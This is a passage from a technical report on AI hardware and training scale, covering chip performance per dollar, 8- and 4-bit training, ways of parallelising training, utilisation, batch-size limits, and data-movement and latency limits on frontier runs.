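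Epoch AI's August 2026 estimate divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. This gives best-selling chips more weight than rarely sold ones, whereas a list of released chips counts every model equally. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar grew unevenly. Until mid-2024 it rose only about 6% a year, because most of the money went to the same chip, the H100. It then began to roughly double each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over, going from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. A switch like this raises the average only while it is under way, so neither period's growth rate is a reliable guide to the longer trend.

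The 49% also depends on the method. Epoch AI fitted a curve to 12 quarters, but the first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40% a year. The GB300 accounted for over half of spending in the last quarter, and without the extra credit for its 4-bit speed, the 40% falls to about 30%. Buyers of the GB300 were paying for 4-bit arithmetic and more memory, since at 16 bits it offers about 1.5 times the H100's speed per dollar, compared with 1.76 times for the slightly older GB200.

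Prices complicate the comparison between companies. Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the H100's measured performance per dollar, although its peak speed is slightly lower. Epoch AI uses the price customers pay for the H100, $26,000 in 2025, but uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, about $4,000. Measured performance per dollar across the market would therefore jump if Google's share grew, even if no chip improved. Export rules lower it. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and buyers spent over $4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025.

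### Useful output on real tasks

Peak speed is a poor measure of how well chips handle some of their current work. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and at each step the model has to take in everything that came before, which depends heavily on memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the total 8-bit speed of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of peak speed therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

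Newer chips explain most of this. Epoch AI models one GB300 as equal to eight H200s (H100s with more and faster memory). The GB300 has only about 2.3 times the H200's 8-bit speed and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth, so much of the eightfold gain must come from 4-bit arithmetic, larger memory and faster links between chips. Epoch AI expects a smaller gain from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which it puts at about 2.2 times the GB300. Both Epoch AI estimates come from a model of the chips' performance and apply to one kind of inference, so they aren't suitable for forecasts about training.

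In training, a chip's real speed often rises less than its peak speed. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises an argument by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU code, that recent training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 reached only about 20% utilisation. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical. If a new chip has three times the peak speed but utilisation falls from 40% to 20%, training runs only 1.5 times as fast.

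### Where the gains came from

In his Hot Chips slides, *NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally compares the company's K20X chip of 2012, which performs 3.94 trillion operations per second, with its H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. That is a thousandfold gain in about ten years. Later slides on the website of the US National Academies add the B200, at 20,000 trillion, for a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years. Dally divides this gain into five sources, with factors of 32, 12.5, 3, 2 and 2, which multiply to 4,800.

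| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× | At most two more halvings |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | Barely |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× | Yes, but slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× | Possibly |
| Larger chip area | – | 2× | Yes, at a higher cost |

Both totals describe peak speed for inference and include the doubling for matrices with a regular pattern of zeros, which ordinary training runs don't get. Dally expects designers to find more ways to use zeros, according to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, but this only helps if developers can set more of a model's numbers to zero without harming the model.

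Matrix instructions worked so well because the chip uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, and a matrix instruction does far more arithmetic than a single multiply-and-add. In slides for the 2021 MLSys conference, Dally gave the energy of a 16-bit multiply-and-add as 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), with an overhead of 30 picojoules, or 2,000%. A 16-bit matrix instruction has a similar overhead, about 24 picojoules, but it uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so the overhead is only 22%. Removing all the remaining overhead would save only 18% of the matrix instruction's total energy.

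In this account, smaller transistors have contributed only a threefold gain in 12 years, or about 10% a year. For decades, until the mid-2000s, engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, so a chip could hold more of them and switch them faster without producing more heat. Transistors have continued to shrink since then, but heat now limits how many of them a chip can use at full speed.

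Larger packages are the easiest gain to repeat. The machines that print chips can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's largest chips were already close to that limit. For Blackwell, Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon so that they work as one GPU, and it can add more. Joining two pieces doubles the speed per GPU but also uses twice the silicon and more power, so it improves speed per dollar much less.

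### How training works with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Shorter number formats have been the largest source of gains. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values and a 4-bit number 16. The numbers in a neural network differ in size by many orders of magnitude, so simple rounding would turn most of the small ones into zero. Developers avoid this by giving each small block of numbers its own scale.

Nvidia's 4-bit format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Suppose one part of a matrix contains 0.11, −0.05 and 0.02, and another part contains 12. With a single scale for the whole matrix, the software divides everything by 2 so that the 12 fits, and the three small numbers round to zero. If the small numbers have their own scale, the software divides them by 0.0183 to get 6, −2.73 and 1.09, which it rounds to 6, −3 and 1. Multiplying by the scale gives 0.11, −0.055 and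 0.018, which are close to the originals. In this format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 8-bit numbers in most matrix multiplications. Each group of 128 inputs shares a scale, as does each 128-by-128 block of weights. The matrix units on DeepSeek's Nvidia chips add up products with limited precision, which causes errors in long sums. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to the chips' simple cores at regular intervals and added them there in 32 bits. It kept attention and a few other sensitive steps in higher-precision formats.

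DeepSeek also kept a more precise copy of the weights, because training changes each weight by tiny amounts. In DeepSeek's 8-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1.125. If an update adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1, however many times this is repeated. The more precise copy accumulates the updates, and after 63 of them its value rounds to 1.125 in the 8-bit format. In DeepSeek's tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

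Training with 4 bits needs further measures. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. They kept some layers in 16 bits and used a mathematical transformation to spread unusually large values across a block. They also rounded gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight, up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. For example, 2.73 had a 73% chance of becoming 3 and otherwise became 2, so the errors cancelled out on average. The model scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the same as a version trained with 8 bits, though its loss was about 1.5% higher.

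The scaling law gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to offset that difference. Suppose half of the loss is reducible and the exponent α is 0.1. A loss 1.5% higher then means a reducible error 3% higher, and offsetting it takes about 1.34 times the compute (1.03^10). If 4-bit arithmetic makes the whole run twice as fast, the developer still reaches the same loss about 1.5 times as fast. The real gain is smaller, since the layers in 16 bits don't speed up.

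Only two halvings remain after 4 bits, and the second would leave each number with two possible values. The benefit per halving has also been shrinking. In Dally's breakdown, going from 32 bits to 8 made chips 16 times as fast, or four times per halving, but going from 8 to 4 only doubled the speed. The work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so shortening long numbers saves a lot of work. With very short numbers, most of the work is in additions, scale factors and moving data. The GB300's 3.1-fold speedup from 8 bits to 4 is an exception, because Nvidia gave more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic.

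### The argument that gains are running out

The idea that specialised chips will hit a limit predates the current AI boom. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much faster each chip should be from its transistors alone. They divided the chip's actual improvement by this estimate and called the result the return to specialisation.

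The returns from better chip design were small. Chips for mining Bitcoin became 510 times as fast for their size in under four years, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7. GPUs for video games improved by up to 16 times, with design contributing a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also found that moving to a new kind of chip gave a large gain only once. They expected chip makers to stop shrinking transistors at 5 nanometres, after which design would be the only source of progress left. For image-recognition networks on reprogrammable chips, they projected a further speedup of only 2.1 to 3.4 times.

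Fuchs and Wentzlaff's results seem to contradict Dally's, which credit smaller transistors with only a threefold gain, because the two methods divide the credit differently. Matrix units take up many transistors, and an older chip would have had no room for them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff count what those extra transistors make possible as a gain from manufacturing, whereas Dally counts it under instructions. On either account, better design can't replace better manufacturing for long.

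The projection has held up less well than the reasoning behind it. Chip makers have since moved from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre processes. More importantly, the limit applies to a fixed calculation. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, describes Bitcoin mining as a confined problem because miners must compute one exact function by brute force. Neural networks tolerate approximate arithmetic, so engineers could change the calculation by using numbers with fewer bits. Fuchs and Wentzlaff did warn that neural networks were too new for a reliable projection.

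Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for his work on short number formats, makes a more recent version of the argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He writes that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that later gains came from features that companies can add only once. His list includes 16-bit numbers, matrix units, stacked memory, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. He argues that any further change of number format would trade speed against memory use. He also expects improvements at the level of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

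Dettmers is right that one-off changes explain most of the headline gains, but sales data contradict his claim about 2018. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, already had 16-bit matrix units and stacked memory. Epoch AI's figures show that the GB200, from 2024, delivers about 2.7 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the A100, after inflation. Shorter number formats don't inflate the GB200's result, because its speed only doubles each time the number of bits halves. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 28% a year over those four years, through finer transistors, larger matrix units and a second piece of silicon.

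According to Together AI, Fu replies that better use of existing chips could bring another order-of-magnitude gain, and that today's models were trained on older hardware. His second point was fair in December 2025, when few developers had trained a model on a large cluster of Blackwell chips. The first is possible but optimistic. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% makes training 2.5 times as fast, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers on a GB300 adds at most a factor of 3.1. A developer who achieved both in full would gain a factor of at most 7.8. Because utilisation can't exceed 100%, such gains can delay a slowdown in hardware by a few years but can't replace annual improvement.

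Speed per dollar at a fixed number format has grown by about 30% a year according to three different calculations: 33% for GPUs from 2006 to 2021, 28% from the A100 to the GB200, and about 30% for the chips sold from 2023 to 2025. About 30% is a reasonable central assumption, which gives a 3.7-fold improvement in five years. Epoch AI's 49% would give 7.3-fold, but that would require something to replace the gain from 4-bit arithmetic. If only smaller transistors continued to help, at the 10% a year that Dally's breakdown implies, the improvement would be 1.6-fold, or less if they cost more to make.

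### Energy, stacked memory and optical links

A chip's speed is its power multiplied by the number of operations it performs per joule. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest GPUs has grown 69% a year since 2007, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Power grew 8.6% a year, from 171 watts to 1,100, while operations per joule grew 55% a year. Most of the gain therefore came from using less energy per operation. Raising the power instead would make chips harder to cool and wouldn't help a company whose electricity supply is limited.

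Further energy savings will have to come largely from memory and wiring. Moving data now takes more energy than calculating with it, according to *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year plan by researchers from universities and chip companies (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026). Suppose moving data takes 60% of a chip's energy. Even if arithmetic used no energy, the chip would be only 1.7 times as efficient. Cutting the energy for data movement tenfold would leave 46% of the original total and make the chip 2.2 times as efficient.

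One way to achieve this is to shorten the distance between memory and processor. Since 2016, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have used high-bandwidth memory, which stacks several layers of memory next to the processor. The first such chip had more than twice the bandwidth of the best older ones. Chen and colleagues want to go further and place memory directly above the circuits that do the arithmetic, with far more connections between them. The main difficulty is heat, because the processor warms the memory and the upper layers make cooling harder.

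Optical links save energy over longer distances. Sending an electrical signal through copper wire takes more energy the further it travels, whereas light in a fibre loses very little. Converting the signal to light and back takes a fixed amount of energy, so optical links help most between chips and between racks. They would therefore improve training across many chips more than the speed of a single chip.

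Chen and colleagues set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which requires doubling efficiency every year. If chips continued to improve at 55% a year, hardware would contribute a factor of about 82, and better models and software would have to supply the remaining factor of 12. But the 55% includes one-time gains from matrix units and 16-bit numbers, so stacked memory and other new designs would have to bring gains of a similar size to maintain that rate.

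## Training one model on many chips and how far that can go

A single H100 running at 40% utilisation would need about 40,000 years to perform the 5×10^26 FLOP that xAI used to train Grok 4. Chip speeds improve only gradually, so developers have mainly shortened training by using more chips. The original transformer took 12 hours on 8 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, while Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model for about two months on around 16,000. The chips in such a run must constantly exchange results. As more chips are added, each does less arithmetic between exchanges and spends more of its time waiting for data.

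### Four ways to divide the work

**Data parallelism** splits each training batch among full copies of the model. Each copy runs on its own chip or group of chips, processes different text, and computes its own estimate of the gradient for every weight. Before changing the weights, the copies average their estimates in an operation called an all-reduce. If there are two copies and their gradients for a weight are 0.2 and 0.4, both use 0.3, so the copies stay identical. Data parallelism is the natural first choice because the copies exchange gradients only once per training step, but every extra copy needs its own share of the batch.

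**Tensor parallelism** divides the matrices inside a layer. The last step of the earlier two-by-two example multiplies the input (5, 6) by a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). One chip can hold the first row and calculate 5 × (1, 2) = (5, 10), while another holds the second and calculates 6 × (3, 4) = (18, 24). The chips then add their results to get (23, 34). They need such a sum after every one or two matrix multiplications, in both the forward and the backward pass, and the next layer can't start without it. Developers therefore use this method for layers too large or too slow for one chip, and almost only between chips with very fast links, such as the eight GPUs that Nvidia's NVLink connects within a server. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), Nvidia researchers divided a model with 8.3 billion parameters among eight GPUs and reached 77% of the ideal speedup. Using data parallelism to go from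 8 GPUs to 512 lowered this only to 74%.

**Pipeline parallelism** divides the model by depth, giving each chip a group of consecutive layers. A chip sends its activations, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, to the chip with the next group, and the corresponding gradients travel back later. This moves little data, so it works over the slower links between servers and suits models that don't fit in one server. Its weakness is idle time. If a whole batch passes through eight stages at once, seven of them are always waiting. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that different stages can work on different pieces. With p stages and m microbatches:

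idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

With eight stages and 32 microbatches, chips are idle for 7/39 of the time, or 18%. If each chip holds two separate groups of layers instead of one, the idle share falls to about 10%, but activations cross between chips twice as often. A schedule from 2024 can eliminate the idle time. Each stage first calculates the gradients that the stage before it needs, then calculates the gradients for its own weights when it would otherwise be idle. This takes about twice the memory.

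**Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Different chips hold different experts, and in each layer the tokens' activations travel to the chips with the right experts and back. It is useful when the experts don't fit in one chip's memory. But if too many tokens go to the same expert, its chip falls behind and the others have to wait. Each expert also processes only a small part of the batch, which makes its matrix multiplications small and less efficient. In a model that sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert processes about 3% of the tokens.

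Large training runs combine several of these methods. The number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method splits the work, so moderate splits from several methods are enough to use a large cluster. Combining them also moves less data than splitting the work very finely with one method.

### A layout for 4,096 GPUs

Falcon-180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, was trained on 4,096 GPUs. Training used 64-way data parallelism, with each of the 64 copies of the model split across 64 GPUs in eight servers by 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism. With a batch of 4.2 million tokens, each copy processed about 65,500 tokens per step.

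*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives formulas for how much data each split moves. The table applies them to this layout for an 80-layer model that represents each token by 12,288 numbers of 16 bits each.

| Split | Ways | What a GPU receives | Amount per step | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 64 | Gradients for its weights | 11 GB | Between servers |
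| Pipeline | 8 | Activations and their gradients | 0.4 GB | Between servers |
| Tensor | 8 | Partial sums in every layer | About 60 GB | NVLink |
| Expert | 1 | Nothing, as the model has no experts | 0 | – |

A step takes about nine seconds if the A100 GPUs run at 40% utilisation. An A100 can receive around 300 GB per second over NVLink but only 25 GB per second from other servers. The tensor-parallel traffic therefore takes 0.2 seconds inside a server and would take 2.4 seconds between servers. Sending the gradients takes about 0.45 seconds, and the software can send many of them during the backward pass.

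The layout also has to fit in memory. AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), keeps two running averages for every weight, and developers normally store a higher-precision copy of the weight as well. Together with the 16-bit weights and gradients, that comes to about 16 bytes per weight. Each GPU in the Falcon layout holds 2.8 billion weights, so it would need 45 GB before storing any activations.

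Most of this is duplication, because all 64 copies of the model store the same optimiser data. A method called ZeRO gives each copy a different 1/64 of it, which reduces the 45 GB to about 12 GB. Each GPU updates only its own part of the weights and then sends the new values to the others. This adds no traffic, since an all-reduce already consists of collecting sums in parts and then distributing them. Fully sharded data parallelism also divides the weights and gradients. This saves more memory but requires more communication, because each GPU has to collect a layer's weights shortly before using them.

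### Utilisation as a measure of success

Utilisation shows how well a layout works. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes combining data, tensor and pipeline parallelism for a model with a trillion parameters. The 3,072 A100s performed 5.02×10^17 FLOP/s, which is 52% of their combined peak of 9.6×10^17.

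Some published utilisation figures include repeated work. To save memory, developers often discard activations after the forward pass and calculate them again for the backward pass. When Google trained its PaLM model on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, the chips ran at 57.8% of their peak rate, or 46.2% counting only the operations the model required, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026). Forecasters need the lower figure to compare a hardware estimate with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. If Narayanan and colleagues' 52% includes such a repeat, the figure for required operations alone is 39%.

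Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on up to 16,384 H100s, with 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 43% utilisation on about 8,000 GPUs and 41% on 16,000. Meta doubled the number of copies but kept the batch the same size, so each copy processed half as many tokens per batch. Doubling the chips still made training 1.9 times as fast. Utilisation was lowest, at 38%, when Meta trained the model on very long passages and had to divide each passage among several chips.

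Good software makes more difference on larger clusters. *MegaScale* (2024), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that sending data during calculations instead of between them raised utilisation by 6.2 percentage points on 256 GPUs. On 12,288 GPUs, the full system's utilisation was 14 points higher than that of Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

Leading developers have since become more secretive, and utilisation figures for the largest runs of 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Dan Fu cites an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, which suggests that utilisation has fallen since Llama 3. Both newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, with smaller matrix multiplications and more traffic between chips. DeepSeek also trained in 8 bits, which doubles the peak speed against which utilisation is measured.

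### Idle stages, slow chips and failures

Utilisation falls in proportion to the time pipeline stages sit idle, so chips that would otherwise reach 50% reach 41% if they are idle 18% of the time. Slow chips have a wider effect, because all copies of the model must wait for the slowest one before they can average their gradients. A single overheated GPU that runs 10% slower than the rest can lower a whole cluster's utilisation from 41% to 37%. The time the other chips spend waiting for it can appear to be a communication problem.

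Failures stop the run, and the developer has to restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimiser data. If a chip fails once every five years on average, 16,384 chips have about nine failures a day. If each failure wastes 15 minutes on restarting and repeating work, the run loses about 9% of its time. A utilisation figure that covers only the time when the cluster is processing batches leaves out this loss, so a reported 41% can be 37% over the whole run. *MLSYSIM* includes checkpoint pauses, slow chips and uneven loads in its measure of efficiency.

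At the same failure rate, a cluster of a million chips would have a failure every 2.6 minutes. With 15 minutes lost each time, training would never progress. A developer would need spare chips and a way to continue training with the remaining copies of the model while one is out of service.

### The critical batch size

Using more copies of the model requires a larger batch, and so does using more pipeline stages, because more stages need more microbatches. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, which reduces the number of training steps needed, but only up to a point.

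In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal and colleagues at Facebook trained an image-recognition network on the ImageNet photographs in one hour, using 256 GPUs and batches of 8,192 images. They raised the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, in proportion to the batch size, but began training at a lower rate. The network was as accurate as one trained with batches of 256. Accuracy fell with batches much larger than 8,192.

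McCandlish and colleagues offered an explanation in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). Different examples give different gradients, and a batch averages them. The gradient noise scale compares this variation with the signal:

noise scale = variance of the gradient across examples ÷ (size of the true gradient)²

Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 1, and the gradients computed from single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The noise scale is then 100. A batch of 100 examples gives an estimate with a typical error of 1, as large as the gradient itself. With 10,000 examples the typical error is 0.1, so a larger batch would improve the step very little.

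The noise scale serves as an estimate of the critical batch size. If B is the batch size and B* the critical one, then reaching a given loss takes:

tokens = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B*)

steps = minimum steps × (1 + B*/B)

| Batch size | Tokens, and so compute | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the critical size | 1.25 × minimum | 5 × minimum |
| The critical size | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
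| Four times the critical size | 5 × minimum | 1.25 × minimum |

If the number of chips grows with the batch size, training time is proportional to the number of steps. Quadrupling the chips from the first row to the second makes training 2.5 times as fast but uses 1.6 times as much compute. The next quadrupling makes training only 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times as much compute.

### What larger batches cost language models

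The noise scale is a poor guide for language models because its derivation assumes a simpler optimiser than AdamW and a loss that curves equally in every direction. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They continued training saved versions of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The critical batch size was the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes.

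The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each) for both models. The noise scale was too low an estimate of it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch size that doubled twice during the run, and it reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps. However, their test for measuring the critical batch size covered only 2 billion tokens, and a longer test might have given a larger value.

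Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained hundreds of models for *Power Lines* (2025) and found that the critical batch size rises roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues had reached nearly the same result in 2024 with a different set-up. Their formula for a batch that needs 20% more data than the minimum is 22.91 × tokens^0.47, which gives 10 million tokens for a run on a trillion tokens and 36 million for 15 trillion. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the best batch size doesn't depend on model size.

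A different optimiser may allow still larger batches. AdamW scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as one matrix and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Khona, Vavre and colleagues compared the two at Nvidia with SOAP, an optimiser that needs more computing resources, in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). Muon and SOAP stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse.

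The larger batches reduced model quality only slightly. One of Nvidia's models, with 30 billion parameters, scored 73.4% on the knowledge test MMLU after training with AdamW and batches of 25 million tokens, and 74.0% with Muon and batches of 75 million. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Muon scored 58.2% with the smaller batch and 55.6% with the larger one, still above AdamW's 54.5%. Most of the weights were in experts, which process only a fraction of each batch, so the full increase in batch size applied only to the shared layers. The runs took up to about 5×10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. DeepSeek had already used a batch of 63 million tokens for its much larger V3 model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

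### Why efficiency falls beyond 2×10^28 FLOP

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a run can become before moving data slows it down. They represent a transformer as a stack of blocks with two matrix multiplications each, and their program searches for the fastest way to divide it among a given number of GPUs. The main version assumes:

- a run of three months, with 20 training tokens per parameter
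- servers of eight H100s, with NVLink inside each server and slower links between them
- a batch of 4.2 million tokens at 3×10^23 FLOP, growing with the sixth root of training compute
- more layers as models grow, and no chip failures

With these assumptions, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when a training run reaches about 2×10^28 FLOP. A three-month run of that size takes around 6 million H100s at 40% utilisation.

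This happens because the work in one step grows more slowly than the number of chips. If training compute rises 100-fold and the run must still finish in three months, it needs 100 times as many chips. The parameters and tokens each increase tenfold, but the batch size increases only 2.2-fold. One step therefore contains about 22 times as much arithmetic, so each chip does roughly a fifth as much work per step as before. Smaller pieces of a matrix multiplication need more data for each operation, so at some point the links between chips can't deliver data fast enough.

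For a server of eight H100s, that point comes when its block of weights is smaller than about 26,400 by 26,400. A 12,288 by 49,152 matrix, typical of a model like Falcon, has fewer entries than that, so splitting it across servers would leave the GPUs idle while data moves over the network. The H100's limit is slightly lower than the A100's 3×10^28 FLOP because Nvidia sped up arithmetic more than it sped up the links. For mixture-of-experts models on H100s, the limit is 7×10^28 FLOP.

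Developers can go past this limit if they accept lower efficiency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so ten times as many GPUs would make training about five times as fast.

### The latency wall near 2×10^31 FLOP

Adding chips can't shorten a training step indefinitely, because a signal takes time to arrive and a chip takes time to start each calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this delay at 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication. The delay hardly matters today because one multiplication takes a chip about 1 to 10 milliseconds.

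A model with 120 layers has two multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, or 480 that must run in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, a training step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can process about 7×10^15 tokens, enough for nearly 400 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training it takes about 2×10^31 FLOP. Under these assumptions, a larger run can't finish in three months, however many chips a company buys.

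If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5× a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, it will reach 2×10^28 FLOP in late 2027 and 2×10^31 FLOP in early 2032. At 4× a year, it will reach these levels in early 2028 and early 2033. The real dates may be later, because Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year after its release, when 5× growth implied a run of 2.5×10^27 FLOP.

### How far these limits can move

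Both limits are sensitive to their assumptions. The table shows how changing one or two of these assumptions affects the limit on efficient scaling.

| Assumption | Limit (FLOP) | Date at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, H100s | 2×10^28 | Late 2027 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1×10^29 | Late 2028 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4×10^29 | Late 2029 |
| Batch size follows Zhang and colleagues | 3×10^30 | Late 2030 |
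| NVLink speed everywhere and shorter delays | 5×10^31 | Late 2032 |
| Batch size follows an older DeepSeek formula | 3×10^33 | Early 2035 |

Batch size matters most, and the evidence on it has changed since 2024. With 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so under Zhang and colleagues' formula the batch grows as compute^0.235. That is faster than the main version's exponent of 0.167 but slower than DeepSeek's 0.327. Measurements by Bergsma and colleagues imply nearly the same rate as Zhang's formula. The main version is probably too pessimistic, because at 2×10^28 FLOP it assumes a batch of 27 million tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3. The row for Zhang's formula is more plausible, but it extrapolates from small models across many orders of magnitude.

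Faster links also raise the limit. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 GPUs by NVLink instead of eight, which goes part of the way towards the case in the third row. The links between racks are still slower, so for chips as fast as the H100 the limit should stay below that row's 4×10^29. Faster chips would need faster links to keep the limit from falling.

The latency wall rises with the square of the batch size and falls with the square of the delay. Tripling the batch size raises the wall ninefold, which postpones it by 1.4 years at 5× annual growth. Cutting delays to a tenth would raise it a hundredfold and postpone it by 2.9 years. But Epoch AI found that latency had improved less since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware. Models with fewer, wider layers would also help, though researchers know little about how much this would reduce performance.

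Data movement plausibly starts to reduce efficiency between 10^29 and 3×10^30 FLOP, a range the trend reaches between late 2028 and late 2030. Cost may stop developers first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Several sites and the open internet

A company that can't get enough electricity in one place can split a training run across several sites. Google and OpenAI have trained frontier models across multiple data centres, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Data parallelism suits this best, because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per step. Light in a fibre covers 2,000 kilometres in about 10 milliseconds, a negligible delay when a step takes several seconds.

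The amount of data is a greater problem than distance. A model with a trillion parameters has 2 TB of 16-bit gradients. To exchange them in five seconds, two sites must each send 3.2 terabits per second, which requires dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that companies will build sites of several gigawatts first. Distance would become a serious obstacle near the latency wall, where a training step lasts about 4 milliseconds, because a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres.

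Ordinary internet connections are far slower. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging 32-bit gradients for DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days per step, or 5,000 years for the whole run. A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each participant take up to 500 steps alone before they combine their changes. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones reduces it by another factor of eight. Together, these methods would reduce the total communication time from 5,000 years to a little over one year.

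The participants' models diverge between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase loses the same fraction, 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of a central cluster for the same result.

The largest training runs over the internet have used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Their compute has grown about 20× a year since 2020, and at that rate they would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last long enough, because volunteers and small companies would have to gather a huge number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

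### Why reinforcement learning is easier to divide

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts don't depend on one another, so different sites can generate them without exchanging data. Each site needs a recent copy of the weights but sends back only text. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB, while an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up tens of kilobytes.

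The sites don't need the latest weights. Developers often let them use a version two to five updates old, so the chips can keep working while new weights arrive. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way in 2025, with more than 800 machines generating attempts over the internet. Those machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster, so scattered machines aren't necessarily the better choice even when the work is easy to divide.

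The updates still need closely connected chips, and each attempt has to be generated one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 17 minutes no matter how many chips are available. For forecasts, the main effect is a delay. If half of a run's compute goes to generating attempts and compute grows 5× a year, the part that has to run on closely connected chips reaches any given limit about five months later.

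### Longer runs instead of more chips

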